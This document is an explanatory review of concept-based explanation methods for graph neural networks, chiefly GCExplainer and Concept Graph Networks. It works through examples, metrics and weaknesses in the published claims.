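# Concept-based graph neural networks: the work of Pietro Barbiero and Lucie Charlotte Magister

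## Finding concepts in a trained graph network: GCExplainer

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data made of nodes and edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in an online discussion, the nodes might be users and the edges replies. GNNs often classify such data accurately, but the lists of numbers they compute along the way mean little to people. Pietro Barbiero and Lucie Charlotte Magister, then doctoral students at the University of Cambridge, tried to make the predictions understandable in terms of concepts. Here, a concept is a group of nodes that the network represents similarly and that a person can recognise, such as "middle node of a house-shaped subgraph". *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced a layer that sorts nodes into concepts and predicts from them. The peer-reviewed version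 appeared in 2023 as *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks*.

The layer joins two older lines of work. Magister and Dmitry Kazhdan contributed concept discovery on graphs, the subject of this section. Barbiero and Gabriele Ciravegna, who was at the Université Côte d'Azur by 2022, contributed classifiers that predict from concepts and produce a logical rule for each class. The two lines were connected through the group of the Cambridge professor Pietro Liò, who co-authored papers in both. Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology lists Barbiero as Liò's research student, with the topic "Towards Interpretable Artificial Intelligence".

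### What a GNN computes

A graph G = (V, E) consists of a set of nodes V and a set of edges E that join them. Nodes may carry features, such as the chemical element of an atom. A GNN uses the graph and these features to compute an embedding for each node, a list of numbers that represents it, through repeated rounds of message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes each round as three operations. For a node i and each neighbour j, the network first computes a message from their current embeddings, mᵢⱼ = MSG(hᵢ, hⱼ). It then pools the messages for node i into one, Mᵢ = AGG({mᵢⱼ}). Finally, it combines Mᵢ with the node's old embedding to get the new one, UPDATE(Mᵢ, hᵢ).

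For example, suppose three nodes in a row, A–B–C, have the values 1, 2 and 3. The message is the neighbour's value, AGG is a sum, and UPDATE adds that sum to the node's own value. After one round, A has 1 + 2 = 3, B has 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 and C has 3 + 2 = 5. A's value does not yet depend on C. In the second round, A becomes 3 + 6 = 9, which includes C's original 3 through B. If C had started at 10, A would still have been 3 after the first round, but 16 after the second. In general, after three rounds an embedding can depend only on nodes up to three edges (three "hops") away.

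If all three nodes start at 1, as they might when nodes carry no features, one round gives 2, 3, 2 and the next gives 5, 7, 5. A and C get the same number even though they are not neighbours, because each is at an end of the row. Nodes that play the same role in different parts of a graph tend to get similar embeddings, and GCExplainer depends on this.

A real GNN applies trained weights and a nonlinear function in each round. The networks discussed below use embeddings of 20 to 50 numbers. A final layer, the readout, turns the embeddings into class probabilities.

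### Why one explained prediction does not explain a class

GNNExplainer, the tool that Ying and colleagues built, starts from a trained GNN and a single prediction Y. It searches for a small subgraph Gₛ and a few node features Xₛ that carry as much information about that prediction as possible:

maximise MI(Y, (Gₛ, Xₛ)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = Gₛ, X = Xₛ)

Here MI is mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The network is already trained, so H(Y) is constant, and the task is to find a subgraph on which the network still gives its prediction a high probability. There are too many subgraphs to try one by one, so Ying and colleagues give every edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjust the weights by gradient descent, and discard the edges that end up with low weights.

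They tested this on graphs with planted motifs, small subgraphs that a good explanation should recover. The most important one here is BA-Shapes, a single graph whose base is a 300-node Barabási–Albert graph. This is a random graph that grows node by node, with new nodes more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, so that a few hubs form. Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "houses" to this base, each with one node at the top, two in the middle and two at the bottom, and then added about 70 random edges as noise. The full graph has 700 nodes without features, and the task is to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the base.

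GNNExplainer returns a subgraph around a single top node, and each of the other 79 top nodes needs its own optimisation. Ying and colleagues proposed a way to combine single explanations into one for a whole class. They choose a reference node near the mean embedding of the class, align the other nodes' explanation subgraphs with the reference node's, and take a median as the "prototype". They do this with ten explanations per class in their appendix, and acknowledge that alignment is hard when neighbourhoods are noisy and varied. The problem is closely related to finding the largest common subgraph, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

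Even with better alignment, a prototype would give only one picture per class, and a class may contain several patterns. For example, the middle nodes of the houses in BA-Shapes all have the same label, but a GNN can separate those on the side where the house joins the base graph from those on the far side.

### The procedure

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) examines a graph network's embeddings instead of searching for important edges. It adapts the ACE algorithm from images to graphs. ACE, developed by Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues, clusters image segments by their activations inside a trained network.

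1. Pass the data through the trained GNN and record every node's embedding after the last message-passing layer.
2. Choose a number k and sort the embeddings into k clusters with k-means. This algorithm places k centres (centroids), assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle.
3. Treat each cluster as a concept.
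4. For each cluster, take the five nodes nearest the centroid and draw each one together with its neighbours up to p hops away. A person then looks at the five drawings and judges what they have in common.

To explain the prediction for a node, the user looks up its cluster and views those drawings. For a whole graph, the user counts how many of its nodes fall under each concept. One molecule in the paper has 53 nodes, which fall under 6 of the 30 concepts found. The most common concept covers 33 of the nodes and shows a row of carbon atoms with hydrogens attached.

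The choice of k-means matters. Magister and colleagues listed eight fine-grained roles they expected to find in BA-Shapes, such as "bottom node on the side away from the attaching edge". K-means on the raw embeddings recovered five of the eight at its best layer. Agglomerative hierarchical clustering and DBSCAN recovered none at any layer, because they grouped neighbouring nodes of the same house instead of nodes with the same role. The comparison is a little rough, since the number of clusters differed between the algorithms.

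### Completeness and purity

Two scores help a user judge the result. The first, concept completeness, is the accuracy with which a simple classifier predicts the task label from the concepts alone. Magister and colleagues adopted it from earlier work on images. They fit a decision tree on the training nodes and measure its accuracy on the test nodes. When the task is to label nodes, the tree works as a lookup table that gives each cluster the most common label among its training nodes.

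The tree is trained on the true labels, so completeness can exceed the accuracy of the network under study. On BA-Shapes, completeness is 0.964 and the network's accuracy is 0.956. Magister and colleagues take a completeness close to the network's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent the network's reasoning well. That seems a bit strong, because a close match shows that the clusters contain enough information to do the task, which is weaker evidence that the network uses them to do it.

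Concept purity measures how similar the examples of a concept are. It uses the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edits, such as adding or removing a node or an edge, that turns one graph into another. A lower score means a purer concept, and zero is best. Suppose the first example in a cluster is a house with five nodes and six edges, and the second is the same house with an extra diagonal edge from a middle node to the opposite bottom node. Deleting the diagonal makes them identical, so the distance is 1. If the second example also includes the base-graph node to which the house is attached, that node and its connecting edge must be removed too, and the distance rises to 3.

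Edit distance takes a lot of computation, so Magister and colleagues compare only the three examples nearest each centroid, and only where the drawings have at most 15 nodes. The score therefore doesn't cover examples farther from the centroid.

### Choosing k and p

GCExplainer leaves both numbers to the user. Magister and colleagues tried nine combinations on BA-Shapes:

| k | Completeness | Purity, 1 hop | Purity, 2 hops | Purity, 3 hops |
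|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

Completeness depends only on k, the number of clusters, because p affects only the drawings. With k = 5, nodes of different kinds share a cluster, and about a fifth of the test nodes are in a cluster where another label has the majority. Most of this mixing disappears with ten clusters. Beyond ten, the team mostly saw the same concept split across several clusters.

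For the house motif, the right p is 2, because two hops from any of its five nodes reach all the others. One hop shows only a triangle around a top node and three nodes in a row around a bottom node, neither of which is recognisable as a house. Three hops extend the drawing across the attaching edge into the base graph and add many nodes that aren't part of the motif.

Magister and colleagues conclude that k = 10 with two hops is the best setting. The completeness scores and the drawings support this conclusion, but the purity scores give it weak support. At k = 10, two hops score just slightly better than one (3.375 against 3.500, where lower is better). The only perfect score in the table is for k = 15 with three hops, a setting that should produce cluttered drawings. The score may be perfect because the calculation excludes drawings over the 15-node limit, so the average could rest on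 a few small ones.

They faced a similar problem with Reddit-Binary, a dataset of discussion threads. With k = 20, purity was better at one hop (2.056) than at two (9.000), but they preferred two hops because the one-hop drawings were too simple to be informative. Tiny subgraphs look alike whatever they come from. They advise using the scores as a guide and making the final choice by looking at the drawings. On BA-Shapes, though, they knew in advance that a house spans two hops, and a user with real data doesn't have that kind of knowledge.

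### Results on seven datasets

Ying and colleagues also built three similar test graphs. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds node features. It has eight classes because a node's class also depends on its community. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches 3-by-3 grids to the same tree. Magister and colleagues also use BA-Grid, which attaches such grids to a Barabási–Albert base.

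The two real-world datasets involve classifying whole graphs. Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a species of *Salmonella*. Reddit-Binary contains 2,000 threads, labelled as question-and-answer sessions or ordinary discussions. Neither dataset has planted motifs to serve as ground truth. Ying and colleagues suggested that a good explanation should show carbon rings and NO₂ groups in mutagenic molecules, and star shapes in question-and-answer threads, where a few experts each reply to many users.

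GCExplainer's scores, with ten clusters for four of the synthetic datasets and thirty for the rest, were:

| Dataset | Completeness | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 3.375 |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 4.923 |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 1.167 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 3.100 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 6.968 |
| Reddit-Binary | 0.967 | 5.400 |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum completeness of 1 and an average of 0.753. The maximum is right, but the seven scores in the table average 0.891, so 0.753 looks like a mistake or a leftover from an earlier set of runs.

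The results are weak on two datasets, BA-Community and Mutagenicity. For BA-Community, Magister and colleagues blame the base graphs, whose 600 nodes dominate the concepts. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the houses contribute 800 nodes. One of the clusters they draw mixes top nodes with bottom nodes, which suggests that the network's embeddings did not separate these roles cleanly. For Mutagenicity, they suspect that k was too low. Rings appear among the concepts, but in molecules of both classes, and the NO₂ group appears in only one of the subgraphs they show. An average purity near 7, on drawings of at most 15 nodes, also means that even a cluster's most central examples differ considerably.

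When the motifs are clear, the drawings are the best argument for GCExplainer. For one node at the top of a house in BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer highlighted the middle nodes of the house and part of the base graph. GCExplainer showed several houses side by side, each with the edge connecting it to the base graph, so a reader can easily see what they share.

Liò's group also looked for concepts in single neurons instead of clusters (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, 2023). Each neuron supplies one number in every node's embedding. The researchers searched for the logical combination of simple node properties that best matched where each neuron was active. In a network trained on molecules, some neurons detected NO₂ groups or carbon rings. Longer training made the neurons harder to interpret, even when test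 accuracy had stopped improving.

### Describing a network without changing it

In *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks*, Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues (2023) combined GCExplainer with Logic Explained Networks to explain a GNN that predicts cancer from slides of breast tissue. Logic Explained Networks, developed by Barbiero and Ciravegna, are classifiers that produce logical rules to explain their predictions.

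But GCExplainer is a post-hoc method, applied after training without changing the model. The readout still computes its prediction from the raw embedding, not the cluster labels, so if a pathologist corrected the concept assigned to a cell, the prediction would stay the same. Training also doesn't encourage the network to produce embeddings that form clean clusters, so a user has to accept whatever k-means finds. In 2022 Magister and Barbiero moved the clustering inside the network, between the message passing and the readout, so that every prediction was computed from the concepts.

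## Building concepts into the network

The new layer, called the concept module, turns each node's embedding into a concept encoding, which is a vector of values between 0 and 1. A small classifier then predicts the label from that encoding. Magister and colleagues call any GNN that contains this layer a Concept Graph Network (CGN).

### From embedding to concept code

Suppose the last message-passing layer gives node i an embedding hᵢ of m numbers. The module first applies a softmax, which makes all the numbers positive and scales them to sum to 1:

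q̃ᵢᵤ = exp(hᵢᵤ) / Σᵥ exp(hᵢᵥ)

It then divides each value by the largest value that any node has in the same position:

qᵢᵤ = q̃ᵢᵤ / (maxⱼ q̃ⱼᵤ + ε)

Here u and v are positions in the vector, j runs over the nodes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, qᵢ, is the concept encoding. The module turns this encoding into a concept code by rounding values of 0.5 or more to 1 and smaller values to 0. Two nodes share a concept if and only if their codes match in every position.

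The preprint's notation doesn't make it entirely clear whether the module takes the maximum across nodes or within each node. The maximum is indexed by node, which suggests the former. An example encoding from Magister and colleagues, [0.21, 0.93], fits this reading. Its values sum to 1.14, so they can't be plain softmax values. If the module divided each node's values by that node's own maximum, the larger value would be 1, not 0.93.

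### A worked example

Magister and colleagues give an example of two nodes with embeddings [−1.2, 2.3] and [2.2, 1.8]. The softmax turns these into [0.029, 0.971] and [0.599, 0.401]. They present these values as the final encodings, so they seem to have skipped the division.

This step divides each value by the largest value in its position, which is 0.599 (from b) in the first and 0.971 (from a) in the second. Node a becomes [0.029/0.599, 0.971/0.971] = [0.049, 1], and node b becomes [0.599/0.599, 0.401/0.971] = [1, 0.413]. The codes are [0, 1] and [1, 0], the same as in the preprint, so the omission doesn't change them here.

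It does matter for a third node, c, with the embedding [1.00, 1.02]:

| Node | Softmax | Code without division | After division | Code with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | [0.029, 0.971] | [0, 1] | [0.049, 1.000] | [0, 1] |
| b | [0.599, 0.401] | [1, 0] | [1.000, 0.413] | [1, 0] |
| c | [0.495, 0.505] | [0, 1] | [0.827, 0.520] | [1, 1] |

The division gives c a concept of its own. Without it, c would fall into the same concept as a, although c's two numbers are nearly equal and a's are far apart.

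### What the division changes

Magister and colleagues point out that an encoding of size m allows up to 2ᵐ concepts. They don't say why, but it follows from the formula that the division is responsible. Softmax values sum to 1, so only one of them can reach 0.5, apart from exact ties. Rounding them directly would give m codes with a single 1, plus the code with only zeros, or m + 1 in all. For m = 10 that is 11 codes, against 1,024 with the division. (Within one batch the exact ceiling is 1,023. A node with only zeros requires the ten maxima to sum to more than 2, and a node with only ones requires them to sum to at most 2.)

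The formula can also make a node's code depend on which other nodes are in the batch, the set of data that the network processes together. The preprint does not discuss this drawback. If node a is removed from the example, the largest value in the second position becomes c's 0.505. Node b's second value then rises from 0.413 to 0.401/0.505 = 0.795, and its code changes from [1, 0] to [1, 1]. As a result, b and c share a concept, although neither node has itself changed.

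This probably matters little for the five synthetic datasets, because each is a single graph that the network processes whole. In the Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary experiments, a batch contains 16 graphs. If the maximum is taken over the whole batch, an atom's concept could depend on 15 other molecules, even though it is meant to explain a prediction about one. Storing the maxima from training and reusing them afterwards would fix this, as would dividing each node's values by its own maximum, which still allows 2ᵐ − 1 codes.

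### How training shapes the concepts

A neural network learns from gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the error. K-means provides no useful gradient, because an embedding either stays in its cluster or jumps to another. The softmax and the division respond smoothly to small changes, so gradients can pass from the classifier back through the encoding to the message-passing weights. If the network confuses top nodes with bottom nodes, training can move their embeddings apart. This encourages clean clusters only indirectly, and Magister and colleagues describe no part of the training objective that directly rewards them.

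Rounding has no useful gradient either, but training doesn't require one, because the classifier receives the encoding before rounding. Two nodes with the encodings [0.55, 1] and [0.95, 1] therefore have the same code, yet the classifier can give them different labels. The concept a person sees is a rounded version of what the classifier uses. *Interpretable Graph Networks Formulate Universal Algebra Conjectures* (2023) describes a related design that avoids this mismatch with a Gumbel-Softmax, a variant of softmax that can pick a single position and still allow training by gradients. Each node then has a vector with exactly one 1, so the classifier's input is the concept itself. However, m positions allow only m concepts.

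Softmax keeps only the differences between the numbers in an embedding, so [2.2, 1.8] and [5.2, 4.8] give the same result. Its output also changes little with the input when one number is much larger than the others. The slope of a softmax value with respect to its own input is q̃(1 − q̃), which is 0.24 for node b but only 0.028 for the clearly assigned node a. In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) applied the scaled softmax after every message-passing layer instead of once at the end. They warn that this repetition could cause information loss and vanishing gradients, but did not find either to be a problem in their experiments.

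### The final classifier

The classifier in a CGN is a Logic Explained Network (LEN), which produces rules. The LEN serves as the readout, so it outputs the label directly.

Magister and colleagues chose a version with an entropy-based layer, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues had introduced in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2022). For every class, this layer gives each input an attention weight that controls how strongly the input reaches the rest of the classifier. It works as follows:

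1. For each input u, add up the absolute values of the weights that connect it to the first layer. Call the sum γᵤ. An input that the classifier hardly uses has a small γᵤ.
2. Turn these sums into shares with a softmax, αᵤ = exp(γᵤ/τ) / Σᵥ exp(γᵥ/τ). The temperature τ is a setting, and a low value exaggerates the differences.
3. Divide the shares by the largest one, so that the most important input has weight 1, and multiply each input by its weight.
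4. During training, add a penalty proportional to the entropy of the shares, H(α) = −Σᵤ αᵤ log αᵤ.

The entropy is highest when all inputs have equal shares and zero when one input has the entire share. Suppose three inputs have sums of 2, 0.5 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5. Their shares are 0.933, 0.046 and 0.021, and after the division their weights are 1, 0.050 and 0.022, so the second and third inputs have almost no influence. The entropy is 0.29, compared with 1.10 for equal shares. Because the penalty is lower when the shares are unequal, the classifier learns to rely on few inputs. Magister and colleagues call this a principle of parsimony. They relate it to a human cognitive bias, citing George Miller's 1956 paper on how much information people can process at once.

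They describe the attention as focusing on a small subset of concepts, which is slightly imprecise because the inputs are positions in the encoding and a concept is a whole code. A LEN that keeps only three positions can still distinguish up to eight codes.

### Whole graphs

When the task is to label a whole graph, such as a molecule, the module averages the encodings of its n nodes before the LEN makes a prediction:

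ŷ = LEN((1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ)

The average is easy to compute, but it loses which values occurred together. For example, one graph might have half its nodes encoded as [1, 0, 0] and half as [0, 1, 1], while another has half encoded as [0, 1, 0] and half as [1, 0, 1]. The two graphs share no node concept, but both average to [0.5, 0.5, 0.5]. *SHARCS* (2023), which adapts the module for data that combine graphs with other formats, raises this objection and instead sums single-position node concepts, so that the graph's encoding reflects how often each concept occurs.

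Averaging also weakens the signal from small structures. If one position is 1 at the three atoms of an NO₂ group and 0 elsewhere, its average over a 53-atom molecule is 0.057. In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of meaningful structure they saw in the averaged embeddings to this dilution.

### Settings

The final message-passing layer must have as many outputs as the encoding has positions, so the encoding size m is a design choice. Magister and colleagues searched over layer widths and learning rates for each dataset and took the number of message-passing layers from GCExplainer. For the two real-world datasets they also searched over the encoding size. They settled on:

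| Dataset | Message-passing layers | Layer width | Encoding size | Learning rate | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 | 7,000 |
| BA-Grid | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| Tree-Cycles | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 | 7,000 |
| Tree-Grid | 7 | 20 | 20 | 0.0001 | 20,000 |
| BA-Community | 6 | 20 | 20 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| Mutagenicity | 4 | 40 | 10 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
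| Reddit-Binary | 4 | 40 | 10 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

These are small networks, and one machine with 16 GB of memory and a consumer graphics card was enough for all the experiments.

According to Magister and colleagues, an advantage over GCExplainer is that users choose only an upper bound on the number of concepts, and the network finds the optimal number itself. The bound is very loose. An encoding of size 10 allows more codes than BA-Shapes has nodes, and one of size 20 allows about a million. "Optimal" also seems too strong, since the number of concepts is just the number of different codes left after rounding. Two nodes with values of 0.49 and 0.51 in the same position are assigned to different concepts even if they match in every other position, so rounding can split a group of similar nodes.

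This may partly explain why the module produced so many tiny clusters on real data. Magister and colleagues attribute them to the less regular structure of molecules and discussion threads, so they reduced the encoding to 10 positions while keeping the other layers at 40. Some very small clusters remained, including a Mutagenicity concept with a single node and a Reddit-Binary concept with three examples. The user still has to tune the encoding size, although it affects the clusters less directly than k did.

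The way they chose the settings is also a weakness. They selected them partly by accuracy on the same test data they used to report the results. They also ran the search on the CGN, then gave the ordinary GNN the same settings. They did this to keep the comparison fair, but it probably favours the CGN a little, because the ordinary GNN might have done better with settings of its own.

### Three names for one module

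Magister and colleagues posted the preprint on 27 July 2022 and revised it on 31 July and 7 August. They introduce the "Concept Encoder Module" in the text but call it the "Concept Graph Module" in several captions, which looks like an earlier name they forgot to change. "Encoder" refers to the step that turns embeddings into concept encodings.

*Human Interventions in Concept Graph Networks*, a talk at a NeurIPS workshop on human-in-the-loop learning in late 2022, renamed the approach again, to "Concept Distillation Module". The name stayed the same in the peer-reviewed chapter, which appeared in the proceedings of the first World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence, held in Lisbon in 2023.

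*Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks* uses "distillation" to mean drawing concepts out of the latent space, the space of the network's own embeddings. In machine learning, the word usually means training one model to imitate another's outputs, but a CGN has no second model to imitate. *ConceptDistil*, a method with a similar name, does work in the usual way, with one model that predicts concepts and another that tries to mimic a black-box classifier.

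### Was it the first GNN explainable by design?

In the preprint's discussion section, Magister and colleagues call their approach the first of its kind to make GNNs explainable by design, meaning the network computes its predictions from the same concepts that explain them. That claim is hard to accept given at least two earlier systems.

ProtGNN, which Zaixi Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, learns typical graph patterns, or prototypes, and uses them to classify new graphs. It finds these patterns with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many candidate subgraphs and concentrates on the promising ones. Users must set the number of prototypes for each class, whereas the number of concepts in a CGN is flexible. Still, ProtGNN's explanations are part of how it predicts, and in 2026 Magister and colleagues wrote that learned prototypes "can be seen as a version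 of concepts".

The other, *Algorithmic Concept-Based Explainable Reasoning* (Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), came from the same circle, with Kazhdan and Liò among the co-authors. Georgiev and colleagues trained GNNs to carry out algorithms. Xuanyuan and colleagues describe the method as a concept bottleneck layer, which makes a network first predict a set of concepts and then use them to reach its answer. In a standard concept bottleneck, people define the concepts in advance and supply labels for them. Georgiev and colleagues could also derive concepts for whole graphs without labels at that level. Their work undercuts even the more careful claim in the preprint's introduction, that the module was the first concept-based, end-to-end differentiable approach to make graph networks explainable by design.

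The CGN's combination of features seems to be new. It discovers its node concepts without concept labels, in a layer that gradients can train, and predicts from them. The preprint's abstract claims roughly this with the phrase "first differentiable concept-discovery approach for graph networks". The 2023 abstract replaced "concept-discovery" with "concept-distillation", which makes the claim safer, partly because few others would use that term. *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks* also cites ProtGNN, which the preprint did not, but still does not cite the paper by Georgiev and colleagues.

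## Reading the explanations and correcting the concepts

To read a CGN, a user first makes the same kind of drawings as in GCExplainer for each concept code, decides what the drawings have in common, and names the cluster. Magister and colleagues drew neighbours up to two hops away for the two datasets with houses and up to four hops away for the other five. The user can then read the rule that the LEN produces for each class.

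In BA-Shapes, one cluster contains middle nodes on the side of the house that joins the base graph, and another contains middle nodes on the far side. The rule assigns a node to the class "middle node of a house" if it belongs to either cluster.

### How a LEN produces a rule

Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues set out the general procedure in their histopathology study:

1. Round each input to 0 or 1, so that every position is either on or off.
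2. Run the trained LEN on the rounded vectors and record the class it predicts for each.
3. Describe each vector that leads to a given class by joining its positions with "and", as in "position 1 is on and position 2 is off". This is one term of the rule.
4. Join the terms for that class with "or".

Suppose, with invented codes, that near-side middle nodes have the code [1, 1, 0] and far-side ones have [0, 1, 1]. The rule is then

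middle ⇔ (c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ ¬c₃) ∨ (¬c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃)

where cᵤ means that position u is on, and ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". Each bracket matches one cluster. LENs also drop inputs that matter little. If this one ignored position 1, the terms would shrink to c₂ ∧ ¬c₃ and c₂ ∧ c₃, which together simplify to "position 2 is on". That rule is shorter, but it no longer mentions the two sides of the house, and a user would have to look up which clusters have position 2 on.

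The rules that Magister and colleagues extracted had fewer than three terms on average. They were at least 90% accurate on all five synthetic datasets and slightly less accurate on Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, which the team attributed to harder tasks and the lack of clear-cut concepts. When the team tried three other kinds of message-passing layer on BA-Shapes and BA-Community, rule accuracy stayed close to the network's accuracy. Both were low for one BA-Community model.

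Magister and colleagues conclude that the rules precisely describe how the model decides. Their measure can't establish this, because it compares the rules with the true labels instead of the network's predictions. If the rules and the network are each right about 90% of the nodes but wrong about different ones, they disagree on 20% of the nodes. Some disagreement is likely, because the rules use rounded values while the LEN predicts from unrounded ones.

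It is also unclear what the 90% refers to. In the main text, Magister and colleagues write that they classify the test nodes with the rules themselves, and contrast this with the decision tree they use for completeness. In the appendix, they describe the accuracy of a decision tree trained to predict the label from the concepts that the rules activate. The two procedures can give very different results. Suppose the rule for top nodes fired only on bottom nodes, and the rule for bottom nodes only on top nodes. Classifying nodes directly with these rules would always give the wrong label, but a decision tree would learn to swap them and score 100%.

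Whole graphs are also harder to explain because averaging the encoding dilutes the signal from a small group such as NO₂. If rule extraction rounds the average at 0.5, that signal counts as off in all but the smallest molecules. The LEN could still use the small value, but the group would not appear in the rule.

### Giving a cluster a name

A rule is only as readable as the names of its concepts, and people cannot always name them. In BA-Shapes, Magister and colleagues found a cluster with a single node, in a house that had a second connection to the base graph. They could explain it because they knew that the dataset contains random edges. They lacked such knowledge about the tiny clusters in Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, and acknowledge that they could not confirm whether these match anything an expert would recognise. They suggest that the users in the three-node Reddit-Binary cluster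 were also active in other threads. The one-node Mutagenicity cluster has no name, and a single example is not enough to show which of its features define the concept.

Larger clusters can mislead too. In BA-Community, two clusters each show the middle node of a house next to the base graph. The houses belong to different communities, which the network infers from node features, and Magister and colleagues could tell the clusters apart only by looking at the class labels. In Mutagenicity, "ring" describes one cluster well but does little to explain the prediction, because the rings again appear in molecules of both classes.

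Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2023), in *GCI*, proposed a way to check a name with a number. GCI stands for Graph Concept Interpretation. An expert writes the proposed meaning as a function h that returns true or false for any graph g, such as "g contains a ring". The score is the share of a concept's examples G for which the function returns true:

q(G, h) = |{g ∈ G : h(g) is true}| / |G|

If 45 of the 50 molecules in a cluster contain a ring, "contains a ring" scores 0.9. With several clusters and candidate names, the scores form a table where the expert can look for the best match.

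Kazhdan and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 random graphs with red, blue or yellow nodes. The clusters from GCExplainer matched the three colours almost perfectly. When the researchers moved a fifth of the examples into other clusters, a change that would be hard to see in a few drawings, the scores fell clearly.

Names that are too broad get high scores. "Contains carbon" would score close to 1 for almost any cluster of drug molecules, so a user should also check how often a name applies in the rest of the dataset. Very small clusters are a problem too, because a name for a cluster with one example can score only 0 or 1.

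A well-matched name doesn't show that the network uses the concept. In another test, Kazhdan and colleagues added squares and purple nodes to some graphs at random, so neither was related to the class. GCExplainer still found clusters for both, and the right names matched more than 70% of the examples. A CGN has an advantage here because its rules indicate which concepts matter for each class.

As a practical test, they trained a GNN to predict whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier. They used seven properties as candidate names: the presence of an aromatic ring and of six functional groups, which are small sets of atoms that determine how a molecule reacts. A classifier told only which of these properties each molecule has reached an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.88 for the GNN. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5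 is chance. The seven properties therefore recover about two thirds of the GNN's advantage over chance. As with completeness, though, a good score doesn't show that the GNN uses these properties.

### Names for cancer cells

Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues faced the naming problem with medical images. They used 400 slides of breast tissue in four categories: normal, benign, in-situ cancer and invasive cancer. A segmentation network located the cells, and each cell became a node with edges to its nearest neighbours. Their GNN put 80.7% of the test slides in the right category and separated cancer from non-cancer in 89.7%.

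They then clustered the cells with GCExplainer. For each slide, they counted the cells in every cluster, divided the counts by the largest one, and gave the results to a LEN. With 128 clusters, the LEN classified one slide as invasive because concepts 8 and 79 were strongly present. The researchers compared cells from the slide with typical examples from the training data. They judged that the cells in concept 8 were probably dividing and that the cells in concept 79 had unusually complex nuclei. Another 17 concepts were present, some more common than these two, but the LEN had discarded them as less important.

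Rapid cell division and abnormal nuclei are plausible signs of cancer, so the explanation makes medical sense. However, it comes from one slide, and the researchers left expert naming of the concepts for future work. They also suggest that the concept module might be an improvement, since their LEN explains the GNN's decisions from outside the network.

### Starting from names

In *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do not have to name the concepts afterwards, because the concepts in their Graph Concept Bottleneck are phrases from the start. A language model generates phrases that might distinguish the classes, such as "Hidden Markov Models" for a network of computer science papers. One encoder turns a node and its neighbourhood into a vector, and another turns each phrase into a vector. The similarity between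 the two vectors is the node's score for that phrase. Training then selects a small set of useful phrases, 30 by default, and a classifier predicts the label from their scores alone.

Each concept has a name, but its score might carry information unrelated to that name. Han and colleagues tested this by replacing the concept phrases with random numbers such as "1" and "99". The random numbers did much worse than the real phrases when there were few concepts, but nearly as well on ordinary test data when there were many. This suggests that the classifier can pick up patterns in the scores whatever the concepts mean. When the mix of classes differed between training and testing, the random numbers failed regardless of the number of concepts. Han and colleagues therefore recommend small sets of about 30 to 50 concepts.

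The method also requires graphs whose nodes have text, such as papers with abstracts or users with posts. It could not describe the houses in BA-Shapes, where nodes have no features. Han and colleagues hope to extend it to molecules.

### Correcting a concept

Because a CGN predicts from its concept encodings, a person can change an encoding and let the LEN predict again. Magister and colleagues call this an intervention and illustrate it with a misclassified node whose encoding is [0.21, 0.93]:

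1. The encoding rounds to [0, 1]. Most nodes with this code belong to grids, so a person has named the cluster "grid nodes".
2. An expert looks at the node's neighbourhood and sees that it is part of a circle.
3. The code for "circle nodes" is [1, 1], so the expert replaces the encoding with [1, 1].
4. The LEN computes a new prediction from the corrected encoding.

The network needs no retraining. The change also leaves other nodes' predictions alone, since message passing has already finished.

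The module would almost never produce the example's encoding of exactly [1, 1]. A node would need the largest softmax value in both positions, and since each node's two values sum to 1, this is possible only if all the nodes have the same values. The LEN therefore receives an input unlike those it was trained on. Using the average encoding of known circle nodes would be safer.

Magister and colleagues report that interventions generally raised test accuracy to over 98% on the synthetic datasets, and to 100% on BA-Grid and BA-Shapes. Accuracy rose much more gradually on BA-Community. On the two real-world datasets, it rose by up to about 10 percentage points with fewer than ten interventions.

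### What could explain the gains

The preprint does not define what counts as one intervention in the real-world result. Even if the test set held only a tenth of the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity, a gain of 10 points would mean about 43 more correct predictions. Fewer than ten edits to single molecules can't produce that many. Each intervention may have changed every node in a cluster, or one position in every test graph.

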